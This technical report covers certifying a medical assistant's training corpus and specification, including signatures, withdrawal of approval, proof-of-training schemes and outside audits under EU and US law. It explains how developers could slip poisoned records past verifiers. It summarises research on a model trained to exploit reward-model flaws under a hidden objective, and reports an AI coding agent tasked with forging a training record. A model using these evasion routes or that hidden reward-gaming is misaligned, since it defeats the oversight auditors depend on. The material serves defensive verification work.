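Someone who steals a signing key can make signatures that look just like the owner's. If every valid signature has to appear in a public log, the owner can spot entries she didn't make, provided someone is watching the log. Without a log, she may learn of the theft only when a forged statement turns up. A thief with a long-lived key can also backdate forgeries, so that nobody can tell which of the old signatures are hers. The log's timestamps help to separate her signatures from the forged ones.

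Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the chief medical officer's email account can sign as her. The account needs strong protection, and the company should suspend her approval rights on the day she leaves.

If nobody checks a signature, nothing visibly goes wrong. The scripts that people used to download face photographs mostly ignored the published hashes, and signatures can be ignored too. Checking only that a signature is valid isn't enough, because anyone with an email address can get a Sigstore certificate, so an attacker can sign a poisoned corpus under their own name. The program also has to check that the signer is on the company's list of approvers. The company can test this every month by giving the training program one altered corpus and one signed by a stranger, and confirming that it refuses to train on either.

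**A change to the corpus after signing** is the easiest failure to detect, because the hash no longer matches. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before use as well as after download. If someone adds a file of records to the folder, a program that checks only the files listed in the manifest will find that they all match, so it must also reject any unlisted file.

Sentry's separate totals can narrow down the source of a change. Gan and Ghodsi have each supplier sign the total for its own records, so a mismatch points to one supplier. The worst response to a mismatch is to re-sign the altered corpus just to clear the error. The signing tool should refuse to sign unless the check results are for the new hash.

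### Withdrawing and renewing approval

A digitally signed statement will verify for as long as copies exist, and the company can't delete its entry from a public log. To withdraw the statement, the company signs a second one that gives the hash of the first, the reason and the date, and adds it to a list of withdrawals. The training program has to check this list before every run. It should not start if it can't get a recent copy, because otherwise an attacker could keep a withdrawn corpus in use by blocking access to the list.

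The company should withdraw its approval if it learns that a claim in the statement was false, that someone stole a key, or that a source contained poisoned data. It also needs to find the models already trained on the corpus, because withdrawing approval doesn't change their weights. At a conference, OpenSSF (2025) presented work on combining signatures with bills of materials so that a company can find which models were trained on a poisoned dataset. The medical company has few models, so a table listing each model with the Merkle root of its corpus could be enough.

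Any change to the files needs a new hash and a new signature, but the company doesn't have to repeat every check:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| One corrected record | That record, and any others with the same error |
| A new delivery from a supplier | Origins, contents and poisoning for the new records; duplicates, coverage and favoured products across the whole corpus |
| A new version of a filter | The test with planted records; every record that the old version would have removed |
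| An edited clause | Contradictions across the whole specification; every record that the clause affects |
| A new edition of the formulary | Every clause and record that mentions a changed dose |
| A new group of users | Gaps in the specification; coverage of the corpus |
| A different base model | A backdoor scan of the new model and of a trial copy trained on the corpus |

The company should check every added or altered record, however few there are. If it skipped the checks whenever less than 1% of the corpus changed, an insider could add almost 10,000 records at a time, about 40 times the 250 that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the pre-training experiments.

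Approval should also expire even if the files haven't changed, because medical advice and methods of attack do change. Six months is a guess at the right period for the assistant, and a company whose formulary changes every month would need a shorter one. At renewal, reviewers should read a new random sample, write new planted records for the filter and use the current versions of the tools. They should also check whether users have run into any of the known exceptions. If the company only changes the date and signs again, the new statement has to keep the old dates next to the old results, so readers can see that nobody has repeated the work.

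## Proving that the certified inputs produced the model

The medical company's signed statement identifies the corpus by its Merkle root. The finished assistant is a separate file of weights, and nothing in that file shows which records it was trained on. The company could get version 7 of the corpus certified, add 5,000 answers that recommend Doloran, train on the mixture and present the result as the certified model. Every hash and signature would still verify. A script that blocks training on unsigned files wouldn't prevent this, because the company runs it on its own machines and can switch it off.

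Researchers have built several kinds of system to link a model to its inputs. Those described here are all still at the research stage, and they differ a lot in what they establish.

### What "trained on this corpus" can mean

Someone who says that the company trained its assistant on the certified corpus could be making any of these claims:

- The company used the certified records.
- The company did not use certain other records, such as the Doloran answers or the test questions.
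- The company did nothing else to the weights, such as running an extra round of training or editing them by hand.

It is much harder to show that a company left a record out of training than that it used one, because using a record leaves traces in the model that a checker can look for. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of the finished model can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that training included a particular record, especially when the model is large. The company instead has to account for every step between the starting weights and the finished ones, and show that none of them used the Doloran answers and that there were no undeclared steps.

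### Checking a transcript of the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem "proof of training data". In their scheme, the developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the records in the order the developer used them, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

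The verifier uses the transcript to retrain only a few segments of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next, because retraining the whole model would take as much compute as the original run. The recomputed weights won't exactly match the reported ones because of small differences in how hardware does arithmetic. The verifier therefore divides the distance between the recomputed and reported checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the result is small.

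For the other segments, Choi and colleagues use a cheaper test. Just after training on a record, a model predicts that record unusually well, and the effect then fades. They measure this as

memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If memorisation of a record jumps at the checkpoint just after its supposed place in the run, the transcript is probably right about that record.

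The same test gives a rough upper limit on how many records the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out records have a jump smaller than some threshold. If the developer had skipped a whole segment, about 10% of its records would also have jumps below that threshold. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment (2% divided by 10%).

A dishonest developer could also work backwards from the finished model, for example by choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the random seed and the order of the data in advance.

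Choi and colleagues report that checking can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run. They call their methods "not provably robust" and accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few records. This is a serious weakness for certification, because a few hundred poisoned records may be enough to compromise a model. The verifier also has to see all the data and weights, which many developers would refuse to show.

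### How Training Witnesses records each step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that memorisation tests can't reliably reveal extra data, because the declared records leave their traces whether or not the developer added others. Their own system records every training step and replays a random few. The replays happen on the developer's machines during training, so the verifier doesn't need expensive hardware. For each step, the system does the following:

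1. Before the step, a recording program takes a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the batch of training records, and a hash of the optimiser state (running averages that the training program keeps alongside the weights).
2. The training program runs the step, and the recording program takes the fingerprint and the state hash again.
3. The recording program computes a random number from everything recorded so far, which decides whether to replay this step. At the setting used in the tests, it replays about one step in 100.
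4. If it replays the step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training step again and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, which includes the hash of the previous entry, with a key that it uses once and then replaces.

The developer must commit to each step's result before learning whether anyone will replay that step, so it can't behave honestly only on the steps that someone will check. The signed chain also prevents it from deleting or reordering entries later.

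Fingerprinting has to be fast, because a model may have billions of weights and the program takes a fingerprint at every step. The program multiplies each row of weights by several fixed sets of random numbers, adds up each set of products, and hashes the sums. Changing one weight changes the sums. If a row has 20 sums, an attacker has to alter at least 21 of its weights, by amounts that exactly cancel out, to leave every sum unchanged.

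The system also limits the size of the program that performs the declared training step. Otherwise a developer could hide a whole dataset inside the program and truthfully report using no other data.

The verifier then checks that each entry starts from the fingerprint the previous one ended with, that the replays succeeded, and that the finished model's fingerprint is in the chain. The entries contain hashes of short overlapping passages from each batch, so the verifier can search for a particular text. An auditor with the assistant's certified corpus could compute the same hashes and check that every batch contains only certified records. The comparison would also show whether the company had used one supplier's records ten times as often as the rest.

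Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training it without the system. The overhead is low partly because the system copies the optimiser state while the processors are exchanging data, and waits for the copy to finish only when it needs to replay a step.

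These measurements come from two processors and 100 million tokens of training. A full training run for a model of that size would use about 40 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. The results are good evidence that the system could handle the assistant, but weak evidence about a frontier model trained on thousands of processors.

### How many false steps would escape

A false step is one where the training program did something other than what the record shows. If the system replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, then k false steps all escape with probability

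(1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1%, the probability that 300 false steps all go undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The same calculation applies to reading a random sample of records.

Suppose the company trains the assistant on 64 records at a time. One pass through the corpus takes 15,625 steps, and the system replays about 156 of them. If the company secretly swaps in 250 poisoned records, one per step, it has about an 8% chance of escaping detection. If it packs them all into four steps, that chance rises to 96%. Liu and Sharma found that the system detected harmful amounts of added, removed and substituted text almost every time, but they spread the changes evenly through the run. Poison packed into a few steps may work less well, but a certifier shouldn't count on that.

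To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four false steps, the system would have to replay about 53% of all steps. For a large pre-training run, that would take a great deal of computation. For a short fine-tuning run, the company could replay every step, which would at least double the computation needed for training.

Short runs create another problem, because the company can easily repeat them. If a dishonest company had a 5% chance of escaping detection each time, it would need about 20 attempts on average to succeed. The verifier therefore has to issue a fresh random value for each run, register the attempt before it starts, and count an abandoned run as a failure.

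The formula also overstates the protection against some kinds of cheating. Training on undeclared records normally changes the optimiser state, which a replay compares in full. An attacker who edits the weights directly might leave that state unchanged and choose edits that cancel out in the fingerprint. The replay could then detect the edits only by comparing a single weight chosen at random. If the attacker had changed 21 weights out of 2 billion, that comparison would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of finding one of them. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof has to cover this case, so the protection it guarantees is far weaker than the formula suggests.

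An attacker may not be able to do anything useful with such edits. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the fingerprint exposed every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own design on a small model.

### The recording program and the starting weights

The recording program runs on the developer's machines, so the verifier has to trust that the developer can't alter it. Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which disguises the program's code and keys to make them hard to read or change. Their mathematical proof assumes stronger protection, in which the program also produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. They chose the disguised version because it is faster.

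They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This was not a full professional security audit. A company with its own engineers and several months would be a more serious opponent, and if it extracted the signing keys, it could forge the whole chain.

The record also starts from whatever weights the developer supplies. If the medical company trained its base model on the Doloran answers and only then started recording, the record would be flawless. Liu and Sharma's guarantee does not cover this case, and they rely on the verifier to inspect the starting weights. When the base is a published model, the verifier can compare its hash with one signed by the publisher. A match rules out a secret first round of training by the company, but not a backdoor that the publisher's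 model already contained.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here the statement would be roughly: "There are records with this Merkle root, and training on them from these starting weights, with these settings, gives these finished weights." The verifier doesn't have to trust a disguised program or see any records.

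Proving that the certified inputs produced the model is hard because training involves so much arithmetic, most of it multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks these multiplications without repeating them, using a method called sumcheck. The developer first commits to the matrices, each of which defines a polynomial. The verifier then asks about randomly chosen points. If the developer's answer to a multiplication is wrong, its polynomial can match the correct one at only a tiny share of the possible points, so the check almost always catches the error.

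Some operations don't reduce to simple multiplication and addition. One is softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. For these operations, both sides agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

VeriLoRA also reduces the amount of training to prove. It uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large weight matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, a typical setting, the developer trains only 65,536 new ones. Liao and colleagues report proving LoRA fine-tuning for open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their proofs cover computing the model's predictions, calculating the corrections, and updating the weights.

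Akgül and colleagues also link the proof of training to the dataset. Before training, the developer publishes the dataset's Merkle root, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of a manifest that lists sources, licences, filters and settings. For each training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared rules. The system then combines these proofs into one.

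Akgül and colleagues report these costs for texts of up to 2,048 tokens:

- 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove each training step
- less than 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof
- 4 to 6 megabytes for the final proof

At that speed, proving the assistant's 15,625 steps one after another would take three to six days. The finished model would also be slightly worse, because the proof replaces some operations with approximations. These approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

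These times are probably optimistic for other models, because the time needed depends on the model, the length of the texts and the number of trained weights.

Akgül and colleagues themselves write that proofs of training remain expensive for large language models. Liu and Sharma call existing methods of this kind too slow to be practical, and cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who designed an auditing system for customers of cloud fine-tuning services, consider both cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves prohibitive for modern language models.

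A June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argues that zero-knowledge verification is possible for frontier training. Liu and Sharma describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. A sketch doesn't settle how much it would cost to prove a real training run, which is the main practical question.

Even a perfect proof covers only the dataset the developer committed to. The verifier has to compare that commitment with the Merkle root in the signed statement, because otherwise the developer could produce a valid proof of training on a different dataset. Akgül and colleagues hash each record together with its source, licence and processing history, which gives a different root from hashing the text alone. The developer should therefore build its Merkle tree in the format the proof system needs before anyone certifies the dataset.

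### Training inside a secure enclave

Secure enclaves, which the Atlas prototype uses, are a simpler way to link the model to its certified inputs. The enclave checks the corpus against the certified root, trains the model, and signs the hashes of the program, the corpus, the starting weights and the finished weights.

Other designs protect only part of the work. Akgül and colleagues describe one in which the enclave protects the program that selects the records and confirms the settings, while most of the calculation happens outside. They argue that enclaves alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used, which is true if the enclave protects only the selection of records. An enclave that loads the corpus and runs all of the training could settle such a dispute if the hardware is secure.

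Researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware in 2025, so a verifier should be wary of a signed statement from a machine that the developer can open up.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can show | Reported cost | Scale reached | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, as proposed by Choi and colleagues | The developer used most of the declared data, in the declared order | As little as 1.3% more computation | 1 billion parameters | Its own tests, which a clever developer may evade |
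| Step records, as built by Liu and Sharma | Each batch matches the declared data, and many undeclared steps are unlikely | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters | The disguised program and the starting weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of LoRA fine-tuning | Every update followed the declared rules; in the design by Akgül and colleagues, it also used only committed records | 17 to 31 seconds per step in that design | 13 billion parameters, reported by Liao and colleagues | The cryptography, the approximations and the starting weights |
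| Secure enclave | The approved program trained on the certified corpus and produced this model | Less than 8% more time in Atlas | Two fine-tuning pipelines in Atlas | The hardware, its maker and whoever can physically reach it |

For the assistant, step records with a replay of every step currently look like the best choice. They work with ordinary fine-tuning, and the extra computation is manageable for a run of this size. An enclave becomes more attractive if the company rents its machines from a cloud provider that has no stake in the result, because the company then can't open the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense if the company refuses to show its records to anyone, but it would have to fine-tune with LoRA.

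### Committing to the model before the test

The company will also want to prove things about the finished assistant, such as how often it answers correctly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cryptographically valid proof can certify a property that the model lacks on fresh data. It found six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable.

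Their remedy depends on the order of events:

1. The developer sends the auditor a commitment to the finished model, after which it can't change the weights unnoticed.
2. The auditor draws test questions at random, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on those questions.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many questions the auditor needs. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on n questions is no higher than t + δ, where δ is a margin for luck. A model that passes then has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ. The chance of wrongly passing a model above that limit is at most

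2e^(−2nδ²),

and the same figure limits the chance of failing a model whose true error rate is within t.

If the certifier accepts a 5% error rate, uses 10,000 questions and sets the margin at 2 percentage points, the assistant passes with up to 7% wrong answers. An assistant with a true error rate above 9% would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With only 1,000 questions, the same confidence needs a margin of about 6 points, and an assistant that passes could be wrong about 17% of the time.

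The auditor can't reuse questions that the developer has seen, so each new version of the assistant needs a new set. If a clinician takes five minutes to write and check a question, 10,000 questions take more than 800 hours. The questions also have to resemble those that patients will ask, because a result based on medical exam questions applies only to exam questions.

If the company is willing to show the auditor its model, neither side needs the zero-knowledge proof. The company can hand over the hash of the weights, wait for the auditor to draw the questions, and let the auditor run the test. This is possible today with ordinary tools.

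The remedy works less well for proofs of training because the developer chooses the training data, whereas an auditor can choose the test questions independently. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person who contributed a record could sign it with their own key, so that the developer could prove where every record came from. They leave an efficient and secure version to future work. In the assistant's case, reviewers check the corpus and fix its root before training starts, which limits the company's freedom to choose harmful data to the extent that their checks were good.

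### What anyone can prove about the specification

A specification affects the model mostly through people's work, so no single calculation takes it as input and produces the weights. Proof of training data therefore has no direct equivalent for specifications.

The company can still prove some narrower claims. It stores the specification hash with its records as part of the certified corpus, so a proof of training can show that every record in the run carried the hash of version 12. The closest existing tools are the manifest and quota checks that Akgül and colleagues describe. They let a developer prove, for example, that each pass through the data used no more than a set number of records from one category. The company could set that limit to zero for records written under older versions.

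The proof would still be valid if a clinician had written an answer without opening the specification or had misread the clause on chest pain.

Work done by models leaves better evidence than work done by people. The company could in principle prove that a language model received the text of version 12 in its prompt and wrote the 200,000 variations in response. If another model grades the assistant's answers during training, the company could include the grading instructions in the declared training step, so that replaying the step would reveal whether a different rubric was used. Either method would prove that a model received the specification, but not that it interpreted every clause correctly.

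Someone has to test the assistant's behaviour to find out whether it follows the specification, and the commit-first procedure suits this well. The company commits to the finished weights and to the hash of the specification, and the auditor then writes new questions for each clause that matters. For the stroke clause, these might be several hundred messages from invented patients who mention a numb arm or slurred speech in passing. The test would measure how often the assistant tells them to call an ambulance, regardless of which document its trainers used.

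## What outside auditors do, and what access they need

So far, the medical company has done nearly all the checking of its own work itself. An auditor, who is independent of the developer, tests whether the company did what its signed statement claims and whether its checks were any good. People use "audit" for several jobs, and the access that is enough for one can be useless for another.

### Five jobs for an outsider

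An outside auditor's simplest job is to **repeat the company's checks on a sample**. The auditor needs the frozen requirements, the sampled records and the first reviewers' verdicts, but should read those verdicts only after reaching its own. The company's pharmacists found 11 minor errors in 2,995 random records, so 300 of those records should contain about one error. If the auditor rereads 300 and finds nine errors, the true rate is probably closer to 3% than to 0.4%, and the corpus fails its 1% limit.

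An auditor can also **test the checking process**. This requires the written procedures, the logs, time with the staff and a way to run its own material through the company's filter, but the auditor may not need to see the corpus. It might write 299 bad records and find that the filter catches 281 of them, and that 14 of the 18 missed records promote a brand without stating anything false. It might also repeat the company's monthly test of whether the training program rejects an altered corpus.

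In both of these jobs, auditors mostly accept the company's idea of what to look for. Auditors who **examine the data directly** decide that for themselves, and need to be able to search every record, along with the provenance records and the specification. They might find that one contractor's answers attribute chest pain to anxiety for 14% of the women who ask and 2% of the men. No single answer would look wrong, and the company would have missed the pattern because it only searched for answers that favoured particular products.

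An auditor that co-signs the statement needs access to the evidence for the claim it is signing. It should compute the Merkle root with its own program instead of copying it from the company's statement. Either a mismatched root or a refusal to sign counts as a finding.

Finally, another body has to audit the auditors. It needs the auditor's working papers and unredacted report, and the power to repeat some of the work. It might find that two readers passed 300 records in an hour, an average of 24 seconds of reading per record. It could also give the auditor a test corpus with 50 known errors and count how many the auditor reports.

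Outside auditors rarely examine training data today. Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When developers give an assessor more access, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

### A work programme for the assistant

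The company's corpus is small enough for an outsider to do the first four jobs in about 200 hours. The figures below are rough guesses, based on two minutes to read a record, 15 minutes to trace one and five minutes to write a planted one.

| What the auditor does | What the company provides | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the Merkle root and the specification's hash | Supervised use of the machine that holds the files | 4 |
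| Compares the emergency and dosing clauses with current guidance, and reads the version history | The specification, internal memos and grading rubrics | 24 |
| Traces 50 new records from each of the four sources | Contracts, raw logs and ways to reach the authors | 50 |
| Rereads 300 records the pharmacists reviewed, then reads 299 new ones | The records, and the first verdicts afterwards | 20 |
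| Writes 299 bad records and runs them through the filter | A copy of the incoming data and an engineer | 25 |
| Searches the whole corpus for patterns of its own choosing | A searchable copy on the company's premises | 48 |
| Interviews reviewers and compares their timesheets with the work they claim | Staff, timesheets and notes | 16 |
| Writes the report and signs a narrow statement | A chance to correct factual errors | 16 |

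The auditor has to draw the random record numbers itself, after the company has signed. The tracing step is fairly weak. If 5% of a source's records had false origins, a random sample of 50 would still have an 8% chance of including none of them. An auditor with time to spare should spend it on more tracing or on the open search.

This programme covers only the inputs. To check that the company trained on them, the auditor would also need the records of the training run.

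### How much difference access makes

The best-known experiment on this is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a language model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, one flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It ended up doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things it had not been trained to do.

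Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and using interpretability tools, which try to identify the concepts a model represents internally. The fourth team could only send the model questions through an API and did not find the objective.

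This result is striking, but only one team lacked access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much each helped. The training documents also described the flaws explicitly, so searching for the right phrase would turn up much of the answer. Someone who plants answers that favour a painkiller won't include a document explaining why.

The experiment by Lamerton and Roger has the opposite strengths. Its poisoned conversations contained no explanation of their purpose, but a monitor that read the training data still did better than auditors who could only question the model. Together the two studies are decent evidence for giving auditors the data, though neither tested data in which an expert attacker had tried to hide the poison from a reader.

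*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only ask the system questions and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and internal calculations, which allow stronger attacks and closer study. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, documents, data and internal test results, which let an auditor examine how the developer built the system and design more targeted tests.

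*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, carries less risk than deeper access, and lets an auditor repeat questions easily. The paper calls this access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

Questioning the assistant is a reasonable way to begin auditing a finished product. But an auditor certifying a corpus needs outside-the-box access from the first day, because questioning the assistant cannot show whether a record came from the clinic it names.

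### Examining data without taking a copy

Developers often refuse access because they fear losing control of the data. An auditor can examine a corpus in three main ways without the data leaving the developer's premises.

**On-site review** is the easiest. The auditor works in the company's office or on a monitored company laptop. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" used in mergers, where a few people see confidential files but take no part in decisions that might exploit them. This works today, but the company may be able to see what the auditor searches for. It may also ban notes, which leaves the auditor unable to support its findings later. A fair compromise is to let the auditor take away record numbers and verdicts but no text. Because the Merkle root fixes every record, a second auditor could then look up the same records.

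**Secure enclaves** can let an auditor test a developer's files without the developer revealing the files or the auditor revealing the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a privacy software group, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 processors, but only with small systems that weren't in production.

**Queries on committed data** use the Merkle root and can already be run with ordinary software. In a corpus of 1,000,000 records, for example, the auditor picks 300 record numbers. The company sends those records with the hashes that tie each one to its position in the certified corpus, so it can't substitute a better record. The auditor sees only 0.03% of the corpus.

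Counts are harder to verify. Suppose the auditor asks how many answers suggest aspirin for a child, and the company replies "none". The hashes can prove that a record is in the corpus, but not that the company counted every match. To check the count, the auditor would have to run its own search program on the frozen files, either under supervision or in an enclave.

Narrow questions can also leak personal data. If only one record concerns a 90-year-old with a rare disease in a named village, the count alone reveals that someone's question is in the corpus. The company could refuse to report counts below ten, but that rule would also hide a handful of dangerous answers. The auditor should be able to settle such cases by reading the records on site.

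### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for what auditors of leading AI companies should do. Its main idea is a scale of AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the lowest level the auditor largely takes the company's word, while at the highest the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

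The table shows what access to training data each level grants. The levels don't mention model specifications, so the fourth column is inferred from the other access they grant.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access bearing on training data | What it would allow for a specification | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements about its training | Testing the model against the text through an API | Any deliberate concealment |
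| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, decision records and interviews | Comparing the text with what staff did | Faults outside the sampled areas |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any area of concern, plus evidence of the kind that proof of training provides | Reading every version, memo and rubric | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of the data, named explicitly | The same, by several independent teams | New kinds of evasion; compromised hardware |

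Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say AAL-1 pilots have already taken place. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 perhaps in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits, although they acknowledge that the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

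The AAL scale is poorly suited to certifying a corpus. It guarantees direct inspection of training data only at AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out, even though the medical company could show an auditor all its records next week. Each level combines access with the audit's length, independence and resistance to deception. That makes sense for a huge company with many models and secret training runs, but a small developer can offer AAL-4's access to data in an audit as short as one at AAL-1. The audit report should then describe the access and the other limits separately, because a single level would mislead readers about one or the other.

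Brundage and colleagues give two warnings that apply to companies of any size. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one, a problem they call portfolio blindness. The audited system may also change afterwards through a new system prompt, filter or data source. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

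### What the EU's AI Act gives an assessor

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders the clearest legal right to see training data. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has approved to check products, examines the developer's quality management and technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", limited to what its task requires and through a remote connection if appropriate. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself.

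The notified body can look inside the model only if other reasonable means have failed and it gives reasons. The Act therefore treats data as ordinary evidence and weights as a last resort. Brundage and colleagues reverse this order, making weights available at AAL-3 and promising inspection of the data only at AAL-4, but the Act's order is better for checking a corpus.

If a system fails the assessment because of its training data, the developer has to retrain it before applying again, and the notified body has to explain what was wrong with the data.

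The documentation for Annex VII has to cover the system's purpose, its main design choices and the output the developer expects. Annex VII doesn't mention model specifications, but the company could hardly describe the assistant's expected output without its specification. Developers of the largest general-purpose models send specifications to the AI Office separately, under the Code of Practice.

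Most high-risk systems never reach a notified body. Developers of AI for hiring, education, credit scoring or policing assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can often do the same if they fully apply recognised European standards. General-purpose models don't go through this assessment at all.

The medical assistant may or may not need an outside assessor. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it goes through the medical-device procedure, and the assessor also gets the access to data set out in Annex VII. If it isn't a medical device but a hospital uses it to sort emergency patients, its developer would do the assessment. The company's lawyers would have to check whether the 2026 amendments change this.

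Those amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those duties apply, Annex VII mainly shows what access a legislature was willing to require.

### American laws and the White House accord

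The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, though not to check training datasets or model specifications. The rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York don't require outside audits.

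The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's duties on catastrophic risk, which include following its own published safety framework. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition would not cover an assistant that gave thousands of people slightly wrong doses.

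The Act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, without naming training data or specifications. An auditor could probably ask for data if the developer's framework promised to remove dangerous biology from it. But the audit section doesn't establish who decides what is necessary. The developer may also insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying and notes. The Act requires developers to publish each model's intended uses, which is its closest equivalent to a specification.

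California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring AI developers to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The minimum criteria cover skill, conflicts of interest and independence. They refer to systems "in operation" and don't mention training data or specifications. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

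The second law, as set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), governs auditors' conduct. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state, meaning one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. This rule could apply indirectly to training data, for example if a company hired someone to audit the records behind the dataset summary that California already requires. AB 1405 does not give the auditor a right to see the data.

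Its most useful rule for a reader is that auditors must list in their report any material gaps in their evidence or access. If the medical company refused an open search of its corpus, the auditor would have to report the refusal.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments, which are that each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

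Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Its four commitments don't mention training data or specifications. They might still imply a need for specifications, because the companies promise that their technology will behave "as intended", and an auditor can't test that without a document stating what the company intended. The companies plan to meet to set standards, which could still cover training data and specifications.

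| Measure | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Does it reach training data? | Does it reach specifications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | For some high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Yes, by name | Partly, through the technical documentation |
| Illinois SB 315 | For the largest developers, from 2028 | Only if the auditor needs it | Only if the auditor needs them |
| California SB 813 | No | Not by name | Not by name |
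| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Only if the audited duty concerns data | Only if the audited duty concerns them |
| White House accord | No; the companies have promised one | Not by name | Not by name |

A company that wants its training dataset and model specification audited in the United States therefore has to write the auditors' access into a contract. The work programme above could serve as a first draft.

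### Objections to outside audits

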